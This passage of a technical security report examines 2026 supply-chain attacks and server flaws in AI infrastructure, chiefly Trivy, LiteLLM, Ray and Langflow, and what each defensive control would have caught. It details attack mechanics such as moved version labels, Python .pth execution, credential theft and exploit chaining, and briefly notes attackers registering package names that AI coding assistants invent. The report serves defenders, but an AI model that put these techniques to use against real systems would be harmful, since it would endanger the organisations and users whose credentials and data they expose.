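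The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version labels and all seven of setup-trivy's to malicious code. Even a team that had not changed its settings for years would have run the new code at its next build. Each replacement carried the author name, date and description of the original, so the project's history looked normal at a glance.

| Malicious part | Available for | Who was safe |
|---|---|---|
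| Trivy program, version 0.69.4 | About 3 hours on 19 March | Users of 0.69.3 or earlier, and of container images identified by digest |
| trivy-action, 76 labels | About 12 hours on 19–20 March | Users of label 0.35.0, or of the hash of a safe commit made after 9 April 2025 |
| setup-trivy, 7 labels | About 4 hours on 19 March | Users of the hash of a safe commit |
| Container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours on 22–23 March | Users of images identified by digest |

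The last two images appeared after Aqua Security thought it had contained the attack. The attacker published them directly to Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images, using separate credentials.

The main file of the altered trivy-action was 204 lines long. Roughly the first half collected secrets and sent them to the attacker. The second half was the genuine scanning code, so users still got the scan report they expected.

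### Why scanners attract attackers

A scanner in a build pipeline usually runs automatically at every build. Snyk counted more than 10,000 workflow files that referred to trivy-action, so one change to it reached many organisations within hours.

Scanners also legitimately do things that would look suspicious in other programs, such as opening every file they can and downloading new lists of flaws from the internet. The attackers took advantage of this by sending the stolen secrets to an address that differed from Aqua Security's by two swapped letters.

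A pipeline that builds and publishes an AI service may hold keys for the code repository, the image store and the cloud account where the service runs. A scanner needs hardly any of these. It needs permission to download a private container image, but no key to check a folder of source code. However, a scan that runs in the same job as the other steps can often reach all their keys. On GitHub's machines, the malware read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the job. On machines that organisations ran themselves, it searched more than 50 locations for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials.

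An earlier, accidental flaw in Trivy had shown the same problem. According to the Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report*, a user who scanned an image directly from a malicious image store could leak credentials for legitimate stores. This happened only if Trivy could pick up cloud credentials from the environment it ran in, according to GitLab's advisory. Users who first downloaded the image with another program and then scanned the local copy were not at risk. Downloading images this way would also have limited the damage in March 2026, as long as the download ran in a separate job whose keys the scanner could not reach.

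### The evidence for "high confidence"

CERT-EU and the Commission have "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy, and give three reasons. The Commission was using a compromised version at the time, the attackers obtained the key on the day of the Trivy attack, and they targeted AWS credentials and cloud systems, as the Trivy malware did.

The compromised version is the strongest of these links, because it put the malware inside the Commission's systems. The date also matters a good deal, because the malicious releases were available only for hours. The choice of target matters less, because many attackers look for AWS keys. As further evidence, Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz had seen the same sequence of actions in other intrusions they tied to TeamPCP, the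 group blamed for the Trivy attack.

This evidence is circumstantial. CERT-EU does not describe a network record of the key leaving the Commission, or say whether the Commission ran the Trivy program, one of the two scripts or both. Still, another explanation would require an unrelated theft of an AWS key on the same day, which seems unlikely.

CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into the Commission's other AWS accounts, although the key would have allowed it. It was still analysing the stolen databases when it published its report. It is not known how the data got from TeamPCP to ShinyHunters, or whether ShinyHunters took part in the break-in.

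The attribution to TeamPCP rests partly on the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", which appeared in the malware. Aqua Security notes that someone else could have put the name there, but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. Australian police arrested two alleged members on 26 August (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*). US prosecutors then announced an indictment of one of them (ThePrint, 2026).

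### Which controls would have stopped the attack

CERT-EU's first recommendation for build pipelines is to pin third-party scripts to a full commit hash instead of a version label. A pipeline that uses the hash keeps running the same code even if an attacker moves the label. GitHub's "Immutable" badge appeared beside labels that the attacker had moved, so it is not a reliable substitute.

Pinning trivy-action to a hash did not protect every team. Before 9 April 2025, trivy-action requested setup-trivy by label, so a team that had pinned an older commit got a safe copy of trivy-action, which then fetched the malicious setup-trivy. A team therefore has to check a pinned script's transitive dependencies as well as the script itself. It also has to check where the hash comes from, because GitHub accepts a hash without checking which copy of a project it belongs to. When the attacker altered Trivy's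 release process, one line appeared to pin a well-known GitHub script but pointed to a commit in someone else's copy of that project.

Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have kept out version 0.69.4. Aqua Security's commercial product adds open-source changes late, after a security review, and the company says the malicious version never reached it. But waiting would not have helped against the moved labels, some of which dated from 2020.

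CERT-EU also advises checking the signatures on updates. This could have exposed the moved labels, because GitHub had signed many of the original commits and the replacements were unsigned. It would probably not have exposed the malicious program, which came from Trivy's own release pipeline. The advisory's list of malicious container images includes an entry labelled "0.69.4-signature", so the pipeline seems to have signed the release as usual.

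Restricting credentials would have limited the theft whichever part of Trivy the Commission used. If the scan had run in a job without an AWS key, the malware would have found none there. If the job needed a key, for example to upload files to one website, the Commission could have limited the key to that task, so that the attackers could not have used it to create a second key or manage other accounts.

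Short-lived credentials are a weaker protection by themselves, and they work best when they cannot be used to create other credentials. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless by 24 March, but the attackers were already using the Commission's key on 19 March. Its permissions would have let them create a longer-lasting key before the first one expired.

Monitoring build systems could have stopped the malware from sending out what it had collected. Snyk reports that unusual outgoing connections first revealed the Trivy attack. A pipeline that allows connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the address that imitated Aqua Security's. But if that failed, the malware could create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and upload the encrypted secrets there, and a pipeline that fetches code from GitHub can hardly block GitHub. This fallback needed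 a token with wider rights than GitHub issues by default, so restricted credentials would have prevented it too.

An alert for any new key on an existing user in the cloud account might have revealed the intruders before the heavy traffic did. CERT-EU lists such keys among the signs to search for in AWS logs.

The Commission might also have shut the attackers out sooner by acting on the news about Trivy. Aqua Security published safe versions and signs of compromise on 20 March, four days before the Commission's alerts. The Commission would have ended the attackers' access if it had replaced every exposed key that day and found the extra one they had created. Version matching would have been too slow to prompt this. The US National Vulnerability Database published the CVE for the attack, CVE-2026-33634, late on 23 March, after Aqua Security had withdrawn the malicious releases. *TeamPCP Supply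 Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue with a repair deadline of 8 April. The Commission's data had been public for eleven days by that deadline.

### Whether scanning is worth the risk

The breach gives some support to the objection that a scanner is one more program to attack, with unusually high privileges, since an organisation that ran no scanner in its pipelines would have avoided the first stage of the attack. The same group also compromised the GitHub script for KICS, another open-source scanner. Hartman reports that the security company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments by early April. According to Otto, investigators later estimated that the wider campaign had exposed over 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up.

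It would also still have had flaws that attackers can find for themselves. In October 2026 the Commission detected another attack, with no publicly known link to Trivy, which leaked the names and email addresses of users of its EU Academy website. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) describes the attack as AI-generated and reports a warning from CERT-EU about ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. CERT-EU thought it "highly likely" that someone had used ARTEX against the bodies it protects, and expected faster and more frequent attacks, but it did not link the tool to the Commission. The Commission has not explained how the October attackers got in, so outsiders cannot tell whether a scan would have found the opening.

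The Trivy attack began with the faulty test that Poutine, Boost Security's scanner for build workflows, had flagged on 29 November 2025, three months before hackerbot-claw exploited it. Fixing the test when it was flagged would have closed the attacker's route.

CERT-EU still recommends regular vulnerability scans after the breach, which seems right because most of the added risk comes from where the scanner runs. Version matching can run on a separate machine with no access to the agency's secrets, using an SBOM that the pipeline produces at each build. The tool that produces the SBOM still has to run on the software, so it needs a pinned version and a job without unnecessary keys. Model-file scanners are easier to isolate because they need only the file and their own rules, so they can run on a machine with no cloud credentials or internet connection.

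## Poisoned library releases: LiteLLM in March and October 2026

On 24 March 2026, five days after the malicious Trivy release, attackers published two malicious versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM on PyPI. On 21 October an attacker published a third by a different route. All three carried LiteLLM's real name, so people who installed or updated the package in the normal way received them.

### What a gateway's keys are worth

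LiteLLM is available as a Python library and as a gateway. The library lets a program call more than 100 language model services in OpenAI's format. The gateway is a proxy server that keeps an organisation's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and other providers in a database. One compromised server therefore exposes the keys to every model account it uses, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users.

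Criminals can easily make money from stolen keys by using them to run AI models and leaving the victim with the bill, a practice known as LLMjacking. For a public body, the exposure of letters and case notes may be a bigger problem than the bill. Staff send these documents through the gateway, and an attacker who controls the server can read them on the way.

The library form is also valuable to attackers because developers install it on their own computers and in build pipelines, often alongside cloud keys and tokens for publishing code. The malicious versions collected those keys and tokens too.

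### Impostor packages and infected ones

Most malicious packages on PyPI are new projects that have to trick someone into installing them. One method is name-squatting, or registering a name easily confused with a popular one, such as the same name with a letter missing. People add 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), so PyPI's staff can't examine each one by hand.

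Dependency confusion exploits installers that look for packages in more than one place. Suppose an agency keeps a package called benefits-rules on its own server, and its installer searches both that server and PyPI. If an attacker publishes another benefits-rules on PyPI with a higher version number, the installer may install the attacker's package.

In the torchtriton attack of December 2022, the attacker registered that name on PyPI, where nobody had claimed it. PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions for developers, needed a component of the same name from PyTorch's own server. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly builds on Linux with pip, Python's standard installer, received the attacker's package instead. PyTorch then renamed the component and reserved the new name on PyPI.

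Attackers can also exploit AI coding assistants, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist and may invent the same name for many users. An attacker can register that name and wait for people to install the package. Hugging Face has a real command called huggingface-cli, but no package had that name until 2024, when Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, uploaded an empty one to test the risk. People downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months.

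A lock file with hashes keeps an impostor from replacing a package the team already uses, but it doesn't help if a developer enters the wrong name when adding a new package. To prevent that mistake, an agency needs someone to approve new packages, or an internal index that holds only approved ones.

An attacker who can infect a package that people already trust needs none of these tricks. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of ultralytics, the library behind recent YOLO image models. They published the first two by manipulating the project's build pipeline. A few days later, they uploaded the other two directly to PyPI with an access token that the project had not revoked. Attackers used the same two methods against LiteLLM in 2026, in the opposite order.

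### March: direct uploads with stolen credentials

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy to look for vulnerabilities. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give three reasons why a compromised scanner could do so much damage there: LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a version, all pipeline steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, believe the malicious Trivy read these credentials during a scan.

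The attackers then uploaded their versions straight to PyPI without changing the source code on GitHub, so a reviewer who read every line there would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, presents this mismatch between source code and published package as the main warning of the incident. Comparing the two can reveal the mismatch. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found no differences.

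Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed within 13 minutes. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the proxy server's main file, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Someone who used LiteLLM only as a library might never have triggered it.

Version 1.82.8 had the same code and an extra file, litellm_init.pth. Python reads files ending in .pth each time it starts. These files usually list additional folders where Python should look for libraries, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

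This also led a developer named McMahon to discover the attack. The malware started a second copy of Python, which read the .pth file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, McMahon traced the problem to the new litellm package and published the findings, which spread across developer forums within an hour. The attackers had not intended to exhaust the computer's memory, and a version that didn't might well have stayed available longer.

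The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to remote computers) and similar secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that users of the official container image were not affected because the image used pinned dependencies and did not install the malicious packages from PyPI. The people at risk were those whose installer fetched the latest version. Some had never chosen LiteLLM, because it was installed as a transitive dependency of another AI tool.

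### Forty minutes, two and a half hours or five and a half

Published accounts differ widely on how long the March versions were available, which matters to an agency deciding which days' build logs to search.

| Source | Reported time | End point |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Quarantine by PyPI |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Quarantine by PyPI |
| Xygeni | About 5.5 hours | Deletion of the files, by 16:00 UTC |

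Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives the longest figure because it counts up to the deletion of the files. PyPI quarantines a package before deleting it, which stops installers from fetching it while staff investigate, so the figure includes hours in which nobody could install the files from PyPI.

LiteLLM, however, puts the quarantine about 40 minutes after the upload, while PyPI puts it about two and a half hours after. PyPI's time seems more reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its download figures fit the longer period better. It counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 780 a minute over two and a half hours. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate of about 1,700 for all LiteLLM versions together. PyPI also received its first user report 79 minutes after the upload, which would be after the quarantine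 began by LiteLLM's timing.

PyPI used the same figures to estimate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations do not specify a version. An agency checking its exposure should search the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, as LiteLLM advises. It also has to look for copies elsewhere, because a container image built at 11:00 still contains the malicious package after PyPI has deleted it.

The number of organisations that lost anything is less clear. The security company CloudSEK identified more than 2,500 that were potentially exposed, and SC Media's headline called them "impacted". That count can't establish whether the malware ran in each organisation or found any useful keys. No public body appears to have confirmed a breach through the March versions of LiteLLM. The European Commission was a victim of the same campaign, but it lost its cloud key through Trivy.

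LiteLLM paused releases for a week and rebuilt its pipeline. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes isolated environments and short-lived credentials. The company brought in the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs to review its systems, pinned the GitHub scripts it used, deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code and began signing its container images. These changes addressed the causes of the March attack fairly directly.

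### October: from a leaked key to version 1.107.0

The October attack began with a key that LiteLLM had leaked on 27 May. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that someone at the company published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

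A key leaked on GitHub remains unsafe even after someone overwrites the file, because people and automated tools may already have copied the key, and GitHub can still show the overwritten commit to anyone who knows its hash. The secret scanning that many agencies use would have reported this leak, but the report is useful only if someone then disables the key.

To propose code changes on GitHub, the agent system held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. LiteLLM had not limited what the token could do. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the agent system and took the token, which gave them control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but tokens of this type are exempt.

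Within hours, the attacker created temporary branches in two internal repositories. The build jobs on these branches sent out the secrets they had access to, including two engineers' tokens. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of both jobs. In LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI providers.

The attacker returned on 21 October. They first tried to change the release pipeline through the usual approval process, but couldn't get approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and changed the pipeline to take its source code from an account called "Berri-AI" instead of LiteLLM's own account, "BerriAI".

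A release normally needed an engineer to start it and a special account to approve it, and that account worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers release a version, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the original rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate accounts to be less conspicuous.

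The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. PyPI received version 1.107.0 at 11:39 UTC, and the container images were available at 11:46. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. in California, where the company is based. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

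Some early reports differ on how the attacker got access. PyTorchKR, following LiteLLM's first statements, wrote that the attacker had probably found a developer's token in the logs of a LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Jensen and Wang's later account replaces that explanation.

This time, using the official container image did not protect operators. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that four image labels on both Docker Hub and GitHub's registry pointed to malicious images. They included "latest" and "main-stable", so an operator who chose the stable label as a precaution could still have received the malware. An operator who identified images by digest would have kept the old one. Customers on LiteLLM's separate enterprise registry were not affected.

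The new malware also used a .pth file to run every time Python started, but without the endless copying that had exposed the March attack. It searched for cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI development tools, and it took the provider keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database. On cloud machines, it could also request the temporary credentials that the cloud provider issues to the machine. It then installed a backdoor, a hidden way to run commands on the computer later.

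Pip is a Python program, so starting it on an infected machine triggers the .pth file and runs the malware again. PyTorchKR therefore advises users to delete the malicious files before they install a safe version with pip. The administrator then has to replace every secret the machine could access, because removing the package doesn't recover stolen keys.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads, though one busy build pipeline can account for hundreds in a day. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already using stolen Amazon credentials to check which AI models each account could run. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

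### What a signature proves

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, and so it gave users no warning.

To sign a file, a program calculates the file's hash and processes it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with access to the private key signed it, but that person may not have had permission, and the file may still be unsafe.

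A provenance record adds a signed description of how the file was made. It can include the source repository, the commit and the build job. This helps users detect a file from an unexpected source, but only if they know what to expect and check for it.

Many open-source projects now use Sigstore, a free signing service that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports. Its "keyless" method replaces the long-lived private key, which an attacker could steal, with a temporary one. A build job proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, signs the file and discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. PyPI's attestations use Sigstore to link a package to the repository and build job that published it.

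In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers had the credentials to upload to PyPI but did not use the project's build process. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, the malicious versions would have had none, and an installer that required them would have rejected those versions. In the earlier ultralytics attack, the two malicious releases uploaded with an old token also had no attestations, but the first two had valid ones because they came from the project's pipeline.

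After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that signing would keep users safe even if someone published a malicious release with stolen registry credentials. That is reasonable for a repeat of the March attack, if users check the signatures, but it doesn't extend to an attacker who can operate the pipeline. In October, a user who followed LiteLLM's instructions for verifying the image's signature would presumably have seen every check succeed.

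A detailed provenance record might have revealed the October attack if it had listed the repository the pipeline took its code from. An automated check for "BerriAI" would have rejected "Berri-AI", though a person could easily miss the hyphen. A standard PyPI attestation names the repository that ran the publishing job, in this case LiteLLM's real one, but it doesn't have to list other code that the job downloads.

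The same limits apply to models. In 2025 OpenSSF released a tool for signing them. It calculates a hash for every file in a model's folder and signs the complete list. This suits large models, whose weights are often split across dozens of files, because one signature covers them all. An agency can use the signature to confirm that its copy is the one the developer released, even if it downloaded the files from a third party.

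However, the signature is still valid if the weights already contained a backdoor when the developer signed them. If a contractor compresses or fine-tunes the model, the developer's signature doesn't cover the new files. The contractor can sign them, but the agency then has to decide whether it trusts the contractor. Signing therefore works best against tampering between the publisher and the agency, which neither pickle scanners nor backdoor detectors are designed to find.

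### LiteLLM's changes after October

During the attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker had not reached. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including tokens it had no evidence the attacker had seen.

LiteLLM replaced its image signing key on 23 October. It had to, because an attacker with access to the pipeline's secrets might have copied the old key and could then sign more files without the pipeline. Users also had to change the key they check against, because the signature on a saved copy of the malicious image still matches the old public key. LiteLLM later published the new key's fingerprint, a short code for confirming that a user has the right key.

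On 15 November LiteLLM moved to keyless signing, starting with a development release of version 1.111.0. There is now no stored signing key to steal, and the public log makes unexpected signatures easier to find. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker would have received a valid certificate by running the real pipeline. The more important protection is an approval step that no single stolen token can switch off.

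Trail of Bits has also reviewed LiteLLM's code, in a programme it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM will send fixes for the most serious flaws to a private registry before it publishes them, because attackers can use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Organisations with access to the registry get extra time to update. An agency that relies on the public version will have to wait, so it should find out before the next serious flaw whether it can get access.

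Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A release can include several files, such as one for each operating system. Before the change, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years. Someone who had pinned the version number without a hash might have installed it. PyPI knew of no case in which this had happened.

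### What each scan would have reported

The table shows the results an agency could have expected from three kinds of check if its build pipeline had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 at 11:45 UTC on 21 October.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Version matching | Signature check | Running the package in an isolated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:39 | PyPI receives the release | No known flaw | Valid | Could detect the theft of credentials |
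| 12:06 | Upwind researcher reports the attack | No known flaw | Valid | Could detect it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release | No known flaw, unless an advisory is out | Valid | Only possible with a saved copy |
| 13:41 | Socket publishes an analysis | Match if the scanner's maker has added the version | Valid | As above |
| About 16:10 | Attacker tests stolen Amazon keys | Match if an advisory has reached the scanner | Valid | As above |

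Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared only two hours after the release, but an agency that scans once a night would not have checked its packages against the new information until that evening. By then the attacker had been testing stolen keys for hours. In March, a scanner could match the malicious LiteLLM versions only after downloading the Python community's advisory, PYSEC-2026-2.

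Other routine scans would not have helped much. Static analysis of LiteLLM's repository would have missed all three versions because the attackers never put the malicious code there. Static analysis of the published package would have been more likely to catch it, although the March code was disguised and the October malware was compiled. A model-file scanner would have had no model to examine, and a scan of the agency's public websites would not have reached a build machine.

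Behavioural analysis, which runs the package in an isolated test, can detect malicious code before anyone has published an advisory. It works only if the test triggers that code, and the 2026 packages differed in whether a test would trigger it.

| Package | Minimum step that runs the malicious code |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Load the proxy server module |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Start Python |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Start Python |
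| mistralai 2.4.6 | Import the package |

A test that only installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 could have reported it as harmless, because the malware ran only when part of the package was loaded. PyPI describes the March malware as running "on install", which is wrong for 1.82.7 but nearly right for 1.82.8, whose malware ran the next time anything on the machine started Python. A careful test should therefore load each main part of a package as well as install it. Even then, malware can evade the test by waiting for a certain date or checking whether it is running in a test.

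A simpler rule is to raise an alarm when a new release contains a .pth file with executable code and the previous release did not. This would have caught two of the three LiteLLM versions without running any code. Some legitimate development tools use such files, so the rule needs exceptions. But a gateway that adds one deserves a closer look.

Package scanners, like pickle scanners, can read a file differently from the software that opens it. In 2025, developers found that uv, a popular Python installer, unpacked some archives differently from other tools. An attacker could have built a package that looked harmless to a scanner but installed different files. PyPI now rejects such archives and found no evidence that anyone had used the trick there.

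The mistralai package is Mistral's library for calling its hosted models. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found a malicious version, 2.4.6, that was part of a coordinated attack. The attack also infected more than 170 packages on npm, the main package index for JavaScript. An agency with an up-to-date inventory could have checked in a few minutes whether it had version 2.4.6 anywhere. It would then have needed to find out whether any program had imported the package, since installing it was not enough to run the malware.

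An agency can't use an inventory of current software to answer the first question for build machines that exist for only a few minutes. A pipeline may install a malicious package, have its keys stolen and shut down before the nightly inventory runs. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts from its users that search old GitHub and GitLab build logs for the malicious versions. The scripts work only if the agency has kept its logs.

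The mistralai attack did not affect LiteLLM. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but according to the project, it does so with httpx, the general web library it uses for every provider, and has never needed Mistral's own package.

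## Exploited flaws in AI servers: Ray, Langflow and LiteLLM

Attackers can often get into an AI server without first tampering with a software release. In Ray, Langflow and LiteLLM's gateway, they used weaknesses that the developers had created by mistake or by design. Version matching works better for these flaws than for poisoned packages, because most of the flaws have a CVE. It still worked badly for Ray, and where it does work, an agency has to decide which matches to deal with first.

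### Ray: a flaw or a feature?

Ray is an open-source program that splits a large computing task, such as training a model, among many computers. Anyscale, the company behind it, says Ray's users include OpenAI, Uber and Netflix. A user submits code, called a job, and Ray runs it. In August 2023 the security company Bishop Fox found that Ray ran jobs from anyone who could reach its job interface over the network, without requiring a login.

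Anyscale disclosed five flaws in Ray that November. TechTarget reported that the company fixed four in version 2.8.1 but disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of a login (CVE-2023-48022). Ray is designed to run other people's code, and Anyscale expects operators to restrict access by running it on a closed network. The company called the lack of a login "a long-standing design decision", according to TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*, but planned to add one later as an extra layer of defence.

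In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers open to the internet, a campaign it named ShadowRay. Anyscale replied that it had received no reports of exploitation. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before the CVE was public. In a second campaign in 2025, attackers built a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that spread from one Ray cluster to the next. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* puts the number of exposed servers at over 230,000, though attackers may have taken over far fewer.

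Oligo complained in part that, because Anyscale disputed the CVE, most static scanning tools did not report it and many development teams never learned that it applied to them. Some had also missed the warning in Ray's documentation.

The CVE record is also incomplete, which would have hidden the flaw even from a scanner that reports disputed CVEs. The original entry in MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives "n/a" for both the product and the version. CISA later added product details, but only for versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two named in the description. A scanner that follows this list will not flag version 2.9 or 2.40, which also have no login.

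Anyscale described its product accurately, and operators who followed the documentation were safe from attackers on the internet. But Oligo seems to have the better argument on whether a CVE was needed. A design that depends on a closed network needs a warning that reaches the people who install it, and a CVE is the warning their tools can read.

From version 2.52.0, Ray operators can require a token, a secret code that works like a password. The token is optional, so an agency cannot tell from the version number alone whether a cluster requires one. It has to check the setting or try to reach the job interface from a machine that should not have access.

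### Langflow's repeated flaws

Langflow is a tool for building AI applications by connecting boxes on a screen. Some boxes contain Python code, so a Langflow server, like a Ray cluster, has to run code that its users supply.

Langflow versions before 1.3.0 had a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that let a stranger take over the server. The function that checked whether a user's code was valid ran part of that code and didn't require a login. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 5 May 2025.

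CISA listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, in July 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), and then CVE-2026-9198 on 4 August. The August flaw let an attacker without a login run code by using several of Langflow's functions in sequence. It affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026), so an agency that had installed version 1.3.0 in 2025 to fix the first flaw still had the August flaw.

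Keeping the server off the internet would have protected it from outsiders in both cases where no login was needed. This precaution is worth taking for software designed to run users' code, without waiting for another flaw to appear.

The August flaw also shows a weakness in sorting findings by severity score. *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) lists its score as 9.8, but a list from the training organisation SANS shows 0. The SANS list also shows 0 for another exploited flaw, so the figure probably means that no score had arrived yet. A tool that sorted its findings by the SANS figure would have put a flaw rated 9.8 at the bottom.

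### LiteLLM and Starlette: two flaws in one attack

Besides the malicious releases of March and October 2026, LiteLLM had several accidental flaws that year. In April it disclosed a flaw in how the gateway queries its database of model keys, and attackers reportedly exploited the flaw within 36 hours.

The next flaw, CVE-2026-42271, involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools, such as a calendar or a case database, through MCP servers. LiteLLM let users test an MCP server before saving it, and for some server types the test started a program of the user's choice on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid key but not that the user was an administrator, so anyone with even the most limited key could run commands on the gateway.

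MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7 and lists the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. The CVE became public on 8 May. NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail* shows that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to act.

The danger was limited because an attacker had to steal a key or already work for the organisation. A flaw in another component could remove that limit. LiteLLM's gateway is built on FastAPI, a toolkit for web services, which depends on a library called Starlette.

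A web request contains a path, which identifies the function the sender wants, and a Host header, which names the website. Starlette used the path to select the function. It also combined the header and the path to rebuild the full web address for other parts of the program. Before version 1.0.1, it did not check that the header was well formed, so an attacker could send a malformed one that changed the path in the rebuilt address. A program that checked the rebuilt address might then treat the request as one for a public page and skip the login, while Starlette ran a protected function.

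This flaw, CVE-2026-48710, became public on 26 May with a medium severity score of 6.5. Six days later, the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could use it to reach LiteLLM's test function without a key, according to CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit*.

Red Hat, which includes LiteLLM in some of its products, gave the LiteLLM flaw a severity score of 8.8 under version 3.1 of CVSS. For a flaw of this kind, this version adds a value for impact to a value for how easy the attack is, then rounds up to one decimal place. The second value includes a factor of 0.62 if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 0.85 if the attacker needs no account.

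| Attack | Impact | Ease of attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM flaw alone, with an ordinary key | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| LiteLLM flaw reached through Starlette, without a key | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |

An agency that repaired only critical flaws, those scoring 9.0 or higher, would have left both components unrepaired. Together they gave an attacker the same power as the flaw in Ray, which also scores 9.8.

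A flaw in a library is hard to score on its own because the damage depends on the program that uses the library. X41 D-Sec, which discovered the Starlette flaw, rated it 7 out of 10 in *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette*, assuming no harm to Starlette itself but serious harm to the systems around it. On 27 May, CISA judged that nobody was exploiting the flaw, that attackers could not reliably automate an attack, and that a successful attack would give them only partial control. It changed the first two judgments on 3 September.

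CISA had added the Starlette flaw to the KEV catalogue the day before, noting that attackers could combine it with CVE-2026-42271. In June, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* had found no confirmation that anyone was using the two together. The listing came three months after the researchers' demonstration, so an agency that waited for it would have gone those three months without acting on the flaw.

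LiteLLM 1.83.7 restricts the test functions to administrators and, according to Help Net Security, updates the gateway's Starlette dependencies. Operators should still check that the installed Starlette is 1.0.1 or later. Other programs that use Starlette need their own fix. GCVE (2026) lists Red Hat's container images for vLLM among those affected.

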